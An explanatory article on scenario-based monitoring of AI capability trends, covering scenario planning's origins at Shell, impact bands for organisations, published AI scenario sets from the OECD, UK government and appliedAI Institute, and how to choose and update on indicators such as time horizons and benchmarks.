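# Scenario-based monitoring of AI capabilities: how developers and deployers decide what to watch and when to act

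## What scenario-based monitoring is and where it comes from

Scenario-based monitoring is a way of planning for a future that nobody can predict well. An organisation describes several courses events could take and works out what it would need to do in each. It then tracks a few measurements that help show which course events are taking. Oil companies and defence planners used scenarios long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). Organisations that build or use AI now apply the method to the capability trajectory of AI models, meaning how the models' abilities change over time.

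Scenario-based monitoring helps organizations that must decide how to prepare for AI capabilities before they know what those capabilities will be. A company that trains models has to decide how much to spend on safety testing before it knows what its next models will be able to do. A public agency that wants to use AI faces a longer wait between decision and result. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a 2026 planning document from Germany's appliedAI Institute, puts procurement for a significant public-sector IT project at 12 to 24 months. The agency may waste money preparing for a leap in capability that never comes, but if it waits for proof, its safeguards may come too late to prevent harm.

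Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, weigh the risks of too little and too much preparation for the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.) Too little preparation could leave dangerous capabilities in use without safeguards. The harm from too much is harder to see, since nobody can count the innovations that were never pursued, and a planner who points to a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues favour measures that would be useful in many possible futures. They say other measures should rest on stated assumptions, with set occasions for reviewing them.

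### From scenario to action

Flood warning is a small-scale example of the method. The council of a river town below a range of hills can describe an ordinary wet season, one in which the river covers the meadows, and one in which it enters the streets. Each is a *scenario*, a coherent account of one way the future could go, which the council uses to test its plans and not as a prediction. The *uncertainties* that separate the scenarios are how much rain will fall in the hills and how much of it the ground will absorb.

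The council controls neither, but it can read a gauge upstream. The water level there is an *indicator*, something observable that the council follows because it helps show which scenario is coming about. Suppose that water takes twelve hours to travel from the gauge to the town and that clearing the low streets takes eight. In the dry season, the council decides that the duty officer must order the streets cleared when the gauge reads three metres. That reading is a *trigger*, a level fixed in advance at which a named person must reassess or act. The council chose three metres, a level that harms nobody at the gauge, because clearing the streets then leaves four hours to spare.

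The *actions* come in two kinds. Cleaning the drains is a no-regret measure because clean drains are useful in every season, while hiring pumps is a conditional measure because they are useful only if the river reaches the streets. Each spring the council holds a *review* of whether three metres was the right figure and whether the river still behaves as it did.

Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell, used the Ganges to explain why this approach can work. In *Scenarios* (1985), he observed that when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood reaches Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. People in Benares can know about the flood about a week ahead because the rain has already fallen. Wack used the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to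 unfold. Much of the skill in planning lies in separating these from the true uncertainties.

The same sorting applies to AI. A data centre takes two to four years from decision to operation, so decisions already made largely fix the computing power available over the next three years. appliedAI Institute therefore excludes data-centre construction from the forces that distinguish its three scenarios for AI progress. To qualify, a force must be highly uncertain over 36 months, affect the speed of progress, and produce trackable signals. The exclusion is not strict, since the institute includes announcements of new data-centre capacity among its signals. The institute also follows the rest of the chain. It names breakthroughs that would make it re-estimate its probabilities, lists 19 no-regret measures and 12 conditional ones, and recommends that planners revisit the assumptions every year.

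Practice tends to be weakest at the step from scenario to action. George Shinkle and two colleagues at the University of New South Wales found the management literature unclear about what an organisation should do once it has its scenarios. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*, they propose scoring each scenario from one to five on probability, repercussions for current business, urgency and disruption to strategy. The organisation then compares the total with the risk it can bear and the risk it is willing to bear, and picks one of five responses: act now, act by a set date, prepare a contingency plan, monitor, or ignore. Two organisations can therefore rightly choose different responses to the same scenario.

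### Scenarios, forecasts and risk scenarios

Unlike a forecaster, a scenario writer doesn't have to commit to a probability or a date. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) defines scenarios as coherent and credible alternative stories about the future, and expressly says they are not projections, predictions or preferences.

Wack argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right in quiet times, so people come to rely on them, and they then fail at the turning points. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982. It shrank by 1.8%. Forecasts about AI can also change substantially in a short time. Sarma and colleagues report that between two rounds of a large survey of AI researchers, a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming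 humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. An organisation whose only plan was based on the earlier survey would have had to start again. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts often omit what a decision-maker most needs. If she learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening, she still knows little about whether anything she does would change that chance.

In practice the distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest, because some scenario sets include likelihoods. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, considered giving likelihoods to its AI scenarios but decided against it, so that readers would attend to each path and the choices that lead to it. appliedAI Institute does give them, with 5% for a plateau, 50% for progress at the recent pace and 45% for acceleration, and calls the figures a decision aid. It also prefers the word "projection",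 since its three accounts differ only in the speed of progress. Other published sets offer further starting points, such as the five narratives in *AI 2030 Scenarios* from GO-Science, the British government's science office. It is hard to judge how much a conditional measure is worth without likelihoods, but including them tempts readers to prepare for the most likely case and forget the others. An organisation with money to allocate will probably need some rough likelihoods, if only to see how far its choices depend on them.

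A risk scenario is narrower than a scenario such as "AI progress speeds up sharply over three years", because it specifies a path from a model's capability to a particular harm. For example, a model learns to find flaws in hospital software, a criminal group gains access to it, and the group shuts down a hospital's records. Some documents call this a threat scenario. Scenario planners start from driving forces and ask where they lead, while people who write risk scenarios usually start from the harm and ask how it might come about. An organisation needs both, since it uses broad scenarios to judge how soon a capability may arrive and risk scenarios to understand why that capability matters.

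### Shell and the oil crisis

Writers on the method usually trace it to Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener at the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made it famous. From 1965 Shell used a system that planned six years ahead on the assumption that existing trends would continue. Its own long-range studies then undermined that assumption by pointing to a market in which sellers would soon have more power than buyers and spare production would disappear. Shell began to experiment with scenarios in 1971, and by 1973 it recommended them throughout the group. Harvard Business Review (2013) credits this work to Pierre Wack, who had been head of planning at Shell's French company, and Edward Newland. Each man led the team at some point in the 1970s.

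In France, Wack and his colleagues first combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's policy on oil, into four scenarios, but these yielded only obvious and conflicting strategies. The planners made progress when they studied what each party to the oil market wanted. In every scenario they drew, Iran's reserves would fall relative to its output, so Iran would eventually prefer higher prices to higher production. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. No country had both plenty of oil and a great need for the money. A sharp rise in price, which had looked like one possibility among several, turned out to be nearly predetermined, with only its date and size uncertain.

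In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top management six scenarios in two families. One family included a disruption of supply in 1975. The other described what would have to be true for the disruption not to happen. The most instructive scenario in this second family needed three "miracles" at once: enormous finds in every oil province, producers willing to drain their reserves for money they could not use, and no war or accident that would require spare capacity. The directors were impressed, but over the following months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. The team tried again in 1973 with scenarios built around managers' own concerns. The oil embargo came that autumn, two years earlier than the scenarios had assumed, and convinced those who still doubted that a disruption would happen.

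Shell's experience is one celebrated success, and the people who tell the story had a stake in it. Wack ran the unit, and two of the three people who wrote the 2005 history worked for Shell. Cornelius and colleagues do admit that Shell's scenarios underestimated the rise of China, the backlash against globalisation and the new scale of terrorism. The management magazine strategy+business is more sceptical and says most companies that write scenarios struggle to base real decisions on them. The better-supported lesson is that scenarios often fail to prompt action, as with the two-thirds who did nothing. Wack's remedy was to change how managers saw the world. A trigger is a more modest remedy that sets out who must act, and at what reading, before anyone is under pressure to ignore the warning.

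### The 2023 review

The move from oil to AI came partly through *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023). The paper addresses companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Koessler and Schuett started with an international standard on risk assessment and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than a hundred techniques. They dropped those that neglect rare disasters or suit only business risks, along with many designed for hardware failures, and kept ten.

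Scenario analysis is one of the ten risk assessment techniques that Koessler and Schuett review. A company picks a few driving forces, such as technical breakthroughs, the number of competitors or relations between the United States and China, and combines them into consistent stories. It then identifies the risks in each story and plans for them. Koessler and Schuett advise doing this for periods from a few months to several years. They add that if events keep turning out as one scenario implies, the company can treat that as a warning sign.

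They acknowledge that there is little evidence that the scenarios people write come true, and that the technique offers no guidance on which forces to choose, so the result depends on who takes part. They rate it "recommended", one grade below risk matrices and structured surveys of experts, and regard none of the ten techniques as a substitute for testing models directly. Their example, a grid that crosses natural gas with government policy, closely resembles the French grid that Wack had found so unhelpful. An AI company that stops at the grid should expect to find it unhelpful too.

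### Developers and deployers

A developer trains AI models, and a deployer uses models, usually made by others, in its own work. Many organisations do both, such as a developer whose engineers write code with the company's own model. But the two roles differ enough that each requires different monitoring for the same scenario.

A developer can test a model before anyone outside the company has seen it, and can assess the likely risks before training starts. In a survey of 51 experts that Koessler and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that AGI companies should assess risks before deployment and 94% that they should do so before training. Developers are also best placed to see how much AI is speeding up AI research, which Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They may not share what they see, since rivals and regulators would read it too. A deployer has to rely on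 published results and, once the model is available, on its own trials. Those trials are useful in their own right because no developer can know how well a model handles a particular agency's files.

Developers and deployers also have different options. A developer can hold a model back, strengthen its safeguards or limit who may use it. A deployer cannot alter how fast models improve, but it can decide which tasks to give them, how closely staff supervise them, which supplier to use and how to train its people. appliedAI Institute describes most of Europe as being in the deployer's position. It says the leading models come largely from American and, increasingly, Chinese organisations, and that this will not change within three years, but that Europe can still build skill in using and governing them.

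Developers and deployers also find out about dangerous capabilities at different times. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern from the day it exists, even before it goes on sale. The developer can know about the capability that day, but the deployer generally doesn't learn of it until the model goes on sale or later, so it has to plan for the possibility that such a model may already exist without its knowledge.

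### Time horizon and doubling time

Developers and deployers both need a common measure of capability, and planners often use the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Testers time skilled people on tasks of many lengths, give the model the same tasks, and estimate the length at which its success rate falls to the stated level.

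A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours may finish in minutes a task that takes a person ten hours. It fails about half of such tasks, so it is not dependable at that length. The same model's 80% horizon will be shorter.

The doubling time is how long a growing quantity, such as the time horizon, takes to double. If the horizon today is *H* hours and the doubling time is *D* months, then after *t* months the horizon will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*D*) hours, provided the trend holds. One trigger that Sarma and colleagues suggest is the point at which AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own. Suppose an organisation adopts this trigger and sets the lower bound at two working weeks, or 80 hours, at a 50% success rate. If the horizon today is ten hours, it must double three times to reach that bound. The organisation then has 18 months to prepare if the doubling time is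 six months, or 12 months if it is four.

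## What low, moderate and high impact scenarios describe

A doubling time describes how fast models improve, but not how much the improvement matters to a given organisation. Planners often label their scenarios low, moderate or high, and use these labels for three different things.

Some people use "impact" to mean the speed of capability gains, so that in a low-impact scenario models barely improve. Risk specialists usually mean the severity of a harm, such as the number of people hurt or the money lost, whoever suffers it. AI developers grade harms this way in their safety policies. A manager more often wants to know how far a scenario would change her own organisation's work, income and plans. An *impact band* is a label for the size of these consequences for one particular organisation.

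The same events can have different labels on different scales. Suppose that models hardly improve for three years, but criminals use a free model to shut down a regional hospital's booking system for a month. The scenario is low on a scale that measures the speed of progress. A national agency might call the harm moderate. The impact is high for the hospital and low for a furniture maker in the next county. A hospital board that hears only that the country is in a "low" scenario can't tell from that label how much danger its booking system is in.

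### Where speed and consequences part ways

An accountancy firm that has so far made little use of AI could be in the high impact band even if models stopped improving tomorrow. Over the next three years, it could hand routine reconciliations and first drafts to existing models. It would then hire fewer juniors and need another way to train its future partners, and clients who knew that the work had become cheaper would ask for lower fees.

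appliedAI Institute makes this argument about its Plateau projection. Current systems can already change much of office work, it says, so adoption would drive the change even if capability didn't. It puts the fall in entry-level employment at 6% to 20% in exposed roles, and treats the consequences of a plateau as the minimum that organisations should expect. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains a similar judgement, that no business-as-usual scenario exists because even wide adoption of current AI can change the nature of work.

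Wide adoption isn't automatic, though. Slow Burn, a scenario in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), combines slower progress with hesitant use. Worries about legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition limit what organisations let AI do, and the economy gains little. The accountancy firm therefore has to consider both how good the models will be and how quickly it and its competitors will adopt them.

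*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of continued rapid progress called Digital-Only AI, in which models take on long professional tasks on a computer but remain poor at physical work. In this scenario, a roofing company with twelve staff would produce quotes faster and keep tidier accounts, but people would still do the roofing. The company's impact band looks low even though capabilities have advanced quickly.

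A roofing company's exposure to AI may not stay low once it counts indirect effects. The Government Office for Science describes two futures with the same level of AI capability. In one, office workers become more productive and better paid, and their spending raises demand for construction. In the other, AI replaces many of them, spending falls, and over time some move into construction at much lower wages. Roofers would gain customers in the first future but face weaker demand and more competitors in the second. An organisation should look at its customers, suppliers and labour market before it concludes that it has little exposure.

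### Three published sets

In a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios that differ in how far AI capabilities advance by 2030. The paper doesn't state the OECD's official views. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed nine technical experts, and had a wider OECD expert group review the results. They described each scenario with nine indicators of ability, from language to robotic intelligence, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

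The team also projected the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, starting from 137 minutes and assuming that this length doubles every seven months.

| OECD scenario | Assumption about the trend | Software task length, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Length doubles once, then stops growing | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days |
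| Progress Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before | More than a month |

These appear to be 24-hour days, since the team converts a month into 43,830 minutes. If so, 24 days is 576 hours, or more than 14 working weeks of 40 hours. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3% it might arrive in 2034. The projections were only one input, and they are more useful for making the scenarios concrete than for predicting when they will arrive.

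The lowest row is already out of date for software. The team used information up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, a group that tests AI models, that put the software figure at about 12 hours that same month, three times the level at which the lowest row projected that progress would stall. Software is only one of seven kinds of task in the projections, and progress could still stall at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues allow for a rapid advance until 2027 followed by a plateau. But an organisation that copied the four-hour figure into its plans as the lower limit would have started with a limit that was already too low.

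The OECD team wants to give governments a baseline for thinking about AI capability, and leaves them to work out most of the consequences. The Government Office for Science includes consequences in its five scenarios. It groups the scenarios into three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties.

| UK scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
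|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can be good or bad. A 5 for security means that AI systems mostly behave as intended and misuse is less severe, while a 5 for labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. The total of a row is therefore meaningless. Scores are relative to what the Office thinks plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability describes systems that write nearly all code and are substantially better than those of 2026.

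The table shows that capability is a poor predictor of the other measures. Open Frontier has less capable AI than Augmented Growth but more displacement and much worse security, because capable models that anyone can download and modify help attackers as well as businesses. Transformation Economy has the same capability score as Augmented Growth, but its unemployment reaches recession levels while Augmented Growth's stays stable, largely because Augmented Growth keeps people involved in most tasks.

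The Office developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It began with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the self-contradictory ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the Office rewrote the scenarios and separated labour displacement from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. It also added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities.

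The scenarios leave out any action by the British government because their main purpose is to test such actions. A department can test a proposed policy against all five futures and see where it fails. It can also choose a future it wants and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. As a result, the scenarios tend to look worse than a future in which the government responds.

appliedAI Institute's three projections cover a shorter period, 2026 to 2029. Since only speed separates them, adoption, policy and social reactions count as consequences. The institute follows signals about new model designs, AI agents, the automation of AI research and robotics, and uses its judgement to turn them into probabilities. It wants to help European decision-makers see which preparations are urgent and how large they should be.

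An organisation can't determine its impact band directly from any of these scenario sets, because the OECD and appliedAI scenarios are ranked by speed and the British ones describe consequences for a whole country. The Government Office for Science therefore asks policy teams to develop narrower versions for their own areas.

### Whether to attach probabilities

appliedAI Institute gives a plateau only 5% because all the developments it follows show strong progress and because planned investment in 2026 exceeds $600 billion. The 50% for continued pace comes from extrapolating recent trends. The 45% for acceleration rests partly on early signs that AI is speeding up AI research, and partly on the timelines of people who run AI laboratories. Those people know the technology well, but they also raise money on the expectation of rapid progress, so their forecasts deserve less weight than the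 institute seems to give them.

Even rough probabilities can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a council could spend £100,000 on a contingency plan that would save it £1 million if progress accelerates and nothing otherwise. The plan is worth the money if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. The institute's estimate of 45% and a sceptic's 15% are both above 10%, so the council needn't decide who is right. If the plan cost £300,000, the threshold would be 30%, and the two estimates would lead to opposite decisions. The council would then have good reason to examine the evidence more closely or look for a cheaper plan.

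Hobbs and colleagues decline to give probabilities because they think the evidence cannot support them. The experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions for 2030 and disagreed widely. Some found it plausible that progress would halt, and others that AI would surpass people. A figure such as 45% can hide such disagreement, and readers may remember the number long after the reasons for it have changed.

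Whether scenarios can be given probabilities also depends on how the set is designed. The probabilities can add up to 100% only if exactly one scenario can come true. appliedAI Institute designed its projections to exclude one another and cover every case, which is feasible when only speed varies. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of its scenarios or move from one to another. Giving its Open Frontier scenario a 20% probability would make little sense when half of it might happen alongside half of Slow Burn. The Office treats likelihoods as outside its scope.

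An organisation deciding what to fund would probably do better to leave probabilities out of the narratives and give a rough probability range only for the question its decision depends on, such as whether progress will accelerate within three years. It can then test its plans against a detailed set of scenarios like the British one without claiming to know how likely each scenario is.

### Giving a scenario its impact band

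An organisation can use the scoring method that UNSW BusinessThink describes to place a scenario in a band. The method adds four ratings to give a total between 4 and 20, but the organisation must decide which totals count as low, moderate or high. It might choose 4 to 9 for low, 10 to 14 for moderate and 15 to 20 for high.

Suppose a hospital scores two scenarios. In one, staff gradually start using AI for letters and appointments. In the other, AI-assisted attackers disable its records for weeks.

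| Criterion | Gradual office use | Records disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5 | 1 |
| Repercussion on current business | 2 | 5 |
| Urgency | 4 | 1 |
| Disruption to strategy | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 12 |

Both scenarios fall in the moderate band, but the one that could close wards ranks below the one about letters, mainly because of its low probability and partly because of its low urgency.

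Adding the ratings causes part of the trouble. Suppose the attack would cost the hospital £50 million and has a 2% chance of happening, while the change in office work would cost £200,000 and has a 90% chance. The expected loss, which is the cost multiplied by the chance, is £1 million for the attack and £180,000 for the office change. The attack's expected loss is more than five times as large, but the attack still gets the lower score. A scale that stops at 5 can't show that one loss is 250 times the size of another, and adding the ratings lets a few extra points for probability offset that difference.

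Leaving out probability would cause a different problem, because planners can always imagine a worse catastrophe and put it at the top of the list. It seems better to base the band on repercussion and disruption alone, which scores the hospital's office-use scenario 4 out of 10 and the attack 10 out of 10. The hospital can then use probability and urgency to help decide how much to spend and how soon. It might also require at least a contingency plan for any scenario that scores 5 for repercussion, however unlikely.

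However an organisation calculates the score, it then compares it with the risk it can bear (its risk capacity) and the risk it is willing to bear (its risk appetite). A hospital with tested paper records and cash in reserve has more capacity than one without them, so it may reasonably just watch for signs of an attack that the other hospital must prepare for now. Appetite should be treated with more caution, because a confident board may accept a risk that would ruin the organisation. In that case, capacity should set the limit.

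### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Evidence for the method is limited. Its creators developed and refined it over seven runs of an executive business course and more than a dozen sessions with consultants. This is reasonable evidence that managers can use the method, but without a comparison group it can't establish that they make better decisions with it.

Older research offers somewhat more evidence about judgement. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker published experiments in which business students who worked with scenarios tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. People are often too sure of their estimates, so a wider range can be an improvement, but a change in stated beliefs does not by itself mean better decisions. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis reported two exploratory studies of company performance, covering British water companies and IT consultancies. They found at most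 tentative links between scenario planning and financial results. Even strong links would be hard to interpret, because a company with the time and money to write scenarios may do well for other reasons.

Wack wanted scenarios to change how managers see the world, and they can also change what managers do. UNSW BusinessThink describes a manufacturer whose planners used AI to turn a bland account of its supply chain into a vivid story about a year-long blockade. The executives then invested in local suppliers and digital resilience. The story may have corrected their neglect of a real danger, but it may equally have misled them into thinking the blockade was more likely than it was, because a vivid account adds no evidence that the event will happen.

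Planners also worry that people shown three scenarios will treat the middle one as the forecast. Labelling them low, moderate and high probably encourages this. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected capabilities in line with the two inner scenarios, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. This is consistent with the worry but doesn't confirm it, because those scenarios may be the most likely.

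The OECD set has an even number of scenarios, so there is no obvious middle one. appliedAI Institute keeps three, but it gives acceleration a 45% probability, which makes the middle projection harder to mistake for a safe assumption. The British set goes further and splits its middle trajectory in two. A reader who expects progress to continue still has to plan for both a stable labour market and one in which only half of the workers replaced by AI find new jobs.

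## Choosing which capability trends to watch

Scenarios are useful for monitoring only if an organisation can tell which one is unfolding. It could track hundreds of measurements of AI, but many would look much the same in every scenario. A good indicator would differ between scenarios. For floods, an upstream river gauge is a good indicator because high water there is common before a flood and rare otherwise. A count of newspaper articles about AI is probably a poor one, since journalists would write plenty of them whether AI boomed, advanced steadily or stalled.

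### How far a reading should shift the odds

An analyst can apply this idea with Bayes' rule. She multiplies the probability she gave each scenario beforehand (the prior) by the chance of seeing the reading if that scenario were true (the likelihood). She then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the new probabilities (the posteriors).

The priors below are those appliedAI Institute gives its three projections. Suppose monitoring shows that, within a year, a model completes without help a software project that would take a person a month. The likelihoods are illustrative and are not taken from any source.

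| Projection | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 5% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1% |
| Continued pace | 50% | 0.4 | 0.200 | 35% |
| Accelerated pace | 45% | 0.8 | 0.360 | 64% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.565 | 100% |

The reading is twice as likely under acceleration as under continued pace, so the odds of acceleration against continued pace double, from 45:50 to 90:50. If the reading were equally likely under all three projections, their probabilities would stay at 5%, 50% and 45%, and the analyst would have learned nothing about which projection was coming true, even if the model was impressive.

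If the year passes and no model has completed such a project, that is also evidence. The likelihoods are then 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the posteriors are about 10%, 69% and 21%. This works only if the analyst set a date, because otherwise she can always say that the project will come later, and no delay would count against acceleration.

Whether an indicator is worth following also depends on the decision it would inform. The council described earlier could buy a £100,000 contingency plan, which was worth the money if the chance of acceleration was above 10%. A year of watching the indicator would move that chance from 45% to either 64% or 21%, so the council should buy the plan either way. The £300,000 version was worth the money only if the chance was above 30%. The indicator matters for that decision, because if the reading did not appear within the year, the chance would fall to 21% and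 the council should not buy the plan.

The likelihoods are the weak point, since nobody can look them up. If the analyst had chosen 0.6 for continued pace instead of 0.4, the chance of acceleration would have risen to only 54%. Having several people write down their likelihoods separately before the reading arrives helps, because afterwards they can easily believe they had expected it. If they can't agree on which scenario the reading would favour, the indicator isn't ready for use.

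A second reading with the same likelihoods would raise the probability of acceleration from 64% to 78%, but only if it were independent of the first. appliedAI Institute tracks SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software, under both the autonomy of AI agents and the automation of AI research. A reader who treats these as separate evidence will count the same rise in the score twice.

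### From driving forces to signals

appliedAI Institute begins with the forces that could change the speed of progress, which it calls drivers, and then looks for signals of each. As with data centres earlier, it asks whether each force is uncertain, observable and able to change that speed. Regulation fails because, in the institute's view, it affects how people use AI more than how fast AI improves. The four drivers that pass are model design, the autonomy of AI agents, the automation of AI research and software engineering, and robotics.

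The appliedAI Institute's dashboard follows 21 signals of these drivers and rates its confidence in each. But a well-chosen driver can still have a poor signal. The institute labels growth in computing capacity a strong sign of either continued pace or acceleration. Suppose the likelihood of seeing that growth is 0.1 under a plateau and 0.8 under each of the other two scenarios. The posterior for a plateau is then about 1%, with 52% for continued pace and 47% for acceleration. The signal nearly rules out a plateau but doesn't change the odds between the other two, which the institute finds hard to separate. The institute rates its confidence in this signal as high because anyone can verify the investment figures, but that doesn't make the signal better at telling the scenarios apart.

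Each reading also needs to point to a single scenario. In the institute's continued-pace scenario, companies deploy more than 50,000 humanoid robots a year by 2028. On the same page, the institute gives 50,000 commercial deployments as a reason to raise the probability of acceleration. Adding a date to the second figure would remove most of the confusion, since 50,000 robots in 2026 would be well ahead of a path that reaches that number in 2028.

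The institute calls the automation of AI research the "swing factor" between continued pace and acceleration. Sarma and colleagues note that developers may need more automation just to keep progress at its present speed, for instance if new ideas are becoming harder to find. A high share of automated research would then be likely whether progress continues at its present pace or accelerates. It would be stronger evidence of acceleration if capabilities were also improving faster than before, so an organisation should interpret the two measures together.

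### Five domains and the questions behind them

Sarma and colleagues arrive at five domains by starting from the questions on which experts disagree and looking for observations that would help settle them.

| Domain | What to follow | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that memorisation can't solve | Can current methods produce genuine reasoning, or will they meet a basic limit? |
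| R&D automation | Share of AI research tasks that AI largely performs, and its part in new research directions | Could AI speed up its own development? |
| Economic utility | Productivity, depth of adoption and national statistics | How long does a new capability take to change the economy? |
| Compute investment | Cost of training models, and whether more computing power still brings gains | Do returns diminish at very large scale? |
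| Sensitive capabilities | Results in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity | Can models carry out dangerous operations, or only supply knowledge about them? |

Few organisations need to watch all five. An accountancy firm planning its recruitment could focus on economic utility and how well models handle long office tasks. Sensitive capabilities matter more to an organisation with a specific risk scenario, such as the hospital whose records criminals might disable.

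*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes "capability bottleneck analysis" for cases like the hospital's. An analyst identifies which missing ability currently limits attackers and asks whether new tools would supply it. Perhaps criminals can already find flaws in the hospital's software but need skilled people to spend several days getting from the first computer they break into to the patient records. In that case, further improvement in finding flaws changes little, and the hospital should watch how much of an intrusion a model can complete by itself.

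The technique is a proposal for future research, so its accuracy is unknown. Gekker and colleagues also warn that harm depends on more than technical ability. They attribute the global disruption from the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack to a combination of a leaked capability, North Korea's strategic aims, the computer systems of Britain's National Health Service and the maturity of Bitcoin. A hospital that monitored only what attackers' tools can do would miss a weakness in its own network.

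### How early each kind of indicator gives notice

Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of signals that people often cite in debates about AI timelines. They rate three as highly robust: trends in computing power, capital investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. They give a low rating to forecasts of a specific year or of economic impact.

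Robustness here means that the evidence is consistent and comes from independent sources. Sarma and colleagues distinguish it from accuracy in predicting dates. Heavy investment is a robust sign that investors expect progress, but many investors can make the same mistake.

Computing power and investment are inputs to AI development, and tracking them can give years of notice because data centres take so long to build. However, they are weak predictors of what the resulting models will be able to do. Sarma and colleagues describe computing power as necessary but not sufficient for new capabilities.

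Capability tests give less warning but address that question directly. A deployer that sees models succeed at a new task may have months or years before its competitors reorganise their work around it. A dangerous capability is a concern from the day it exists, so tests may give no warning at all, and security measures can't wait for widespread use.

Effects in use, such as changes in productivity or employment, appear last, when the consequences have already begun. But they can expose a gap between test scores and real work. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them. The trial is a poor guide to current models because it used tools from early 2025, but it shows how a capability can fail to produce the expected effect.

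Measures of use can also fail to show how much work agents do. appliedAI Institute cites a Deloitte survey in which 67% of enterprises had moved at least one AI agent project from pilot to production, up from 23% in 2024. A bank with one small agent that sorts invoices counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its compliance department around agents. The average length or value of the work agents complete would be more informative for a planner.

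Sarma and colleagues think that governments can wait for observed effects before adopting policies on jobs and training, but must build the capacity to respond years earlier. Similarly, a company can wait for evidence before it retrains its staff, provided that it already has the trainers.

Organisations have good reason to follow at least one indicator of each kind, partly because they can learn from cases where the indicators diverge. If investment rises but capabilities don't, returns to scale may be diminishing. If capabilities rise but productivity doesn't, the obstacle is probably adoption, and an organisation might learn more from visiting firms that use AI well than from more test results.

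### How indicators wear out

Capability tests tend to lose their value quickly. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and many later models clustered in the high 80s. Sarma and colleagues cite this as an example of saturation, which occurs when the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them.

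In Bayesian terms, saturation means that the likelihoods of a result under different scenarios converge. Suppose the best score on a test is 92%, and an analyst puts the likelihood of a score above 95% next year at 0.5 under a plateau, 0.85 under continued pace and 0.95 under acceleration. If a model then scores above 95%, the analyst's probability of acceleration rises only from 45% to 49%. The same test might have been highly informative when the best score was 30%.

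A test can also mislead if its questions were in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Sarma and colleagues report research in which GPT-4 guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which raised the suspicion that the test was in its training data. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, avoids this by using problems published after a model's training data ends. New problems don't prevent saturation, though. The best LiveCodeBench score on appliedAI Institute's dashboard is already 91.7%.

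That dashboard shows how easily readings go out of date. appliedAI Institute last updated it on 6 August 2026, with an expert review the same day. The dashboard listed 84.6% as the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Sarma and colleagues had recorded roughly 85% for the same model on 20 February. The institute estimated that scores on the test were rising by 5 to 10 percentage points a quarter, so a reading unchanged for more than five months was probably out of date.

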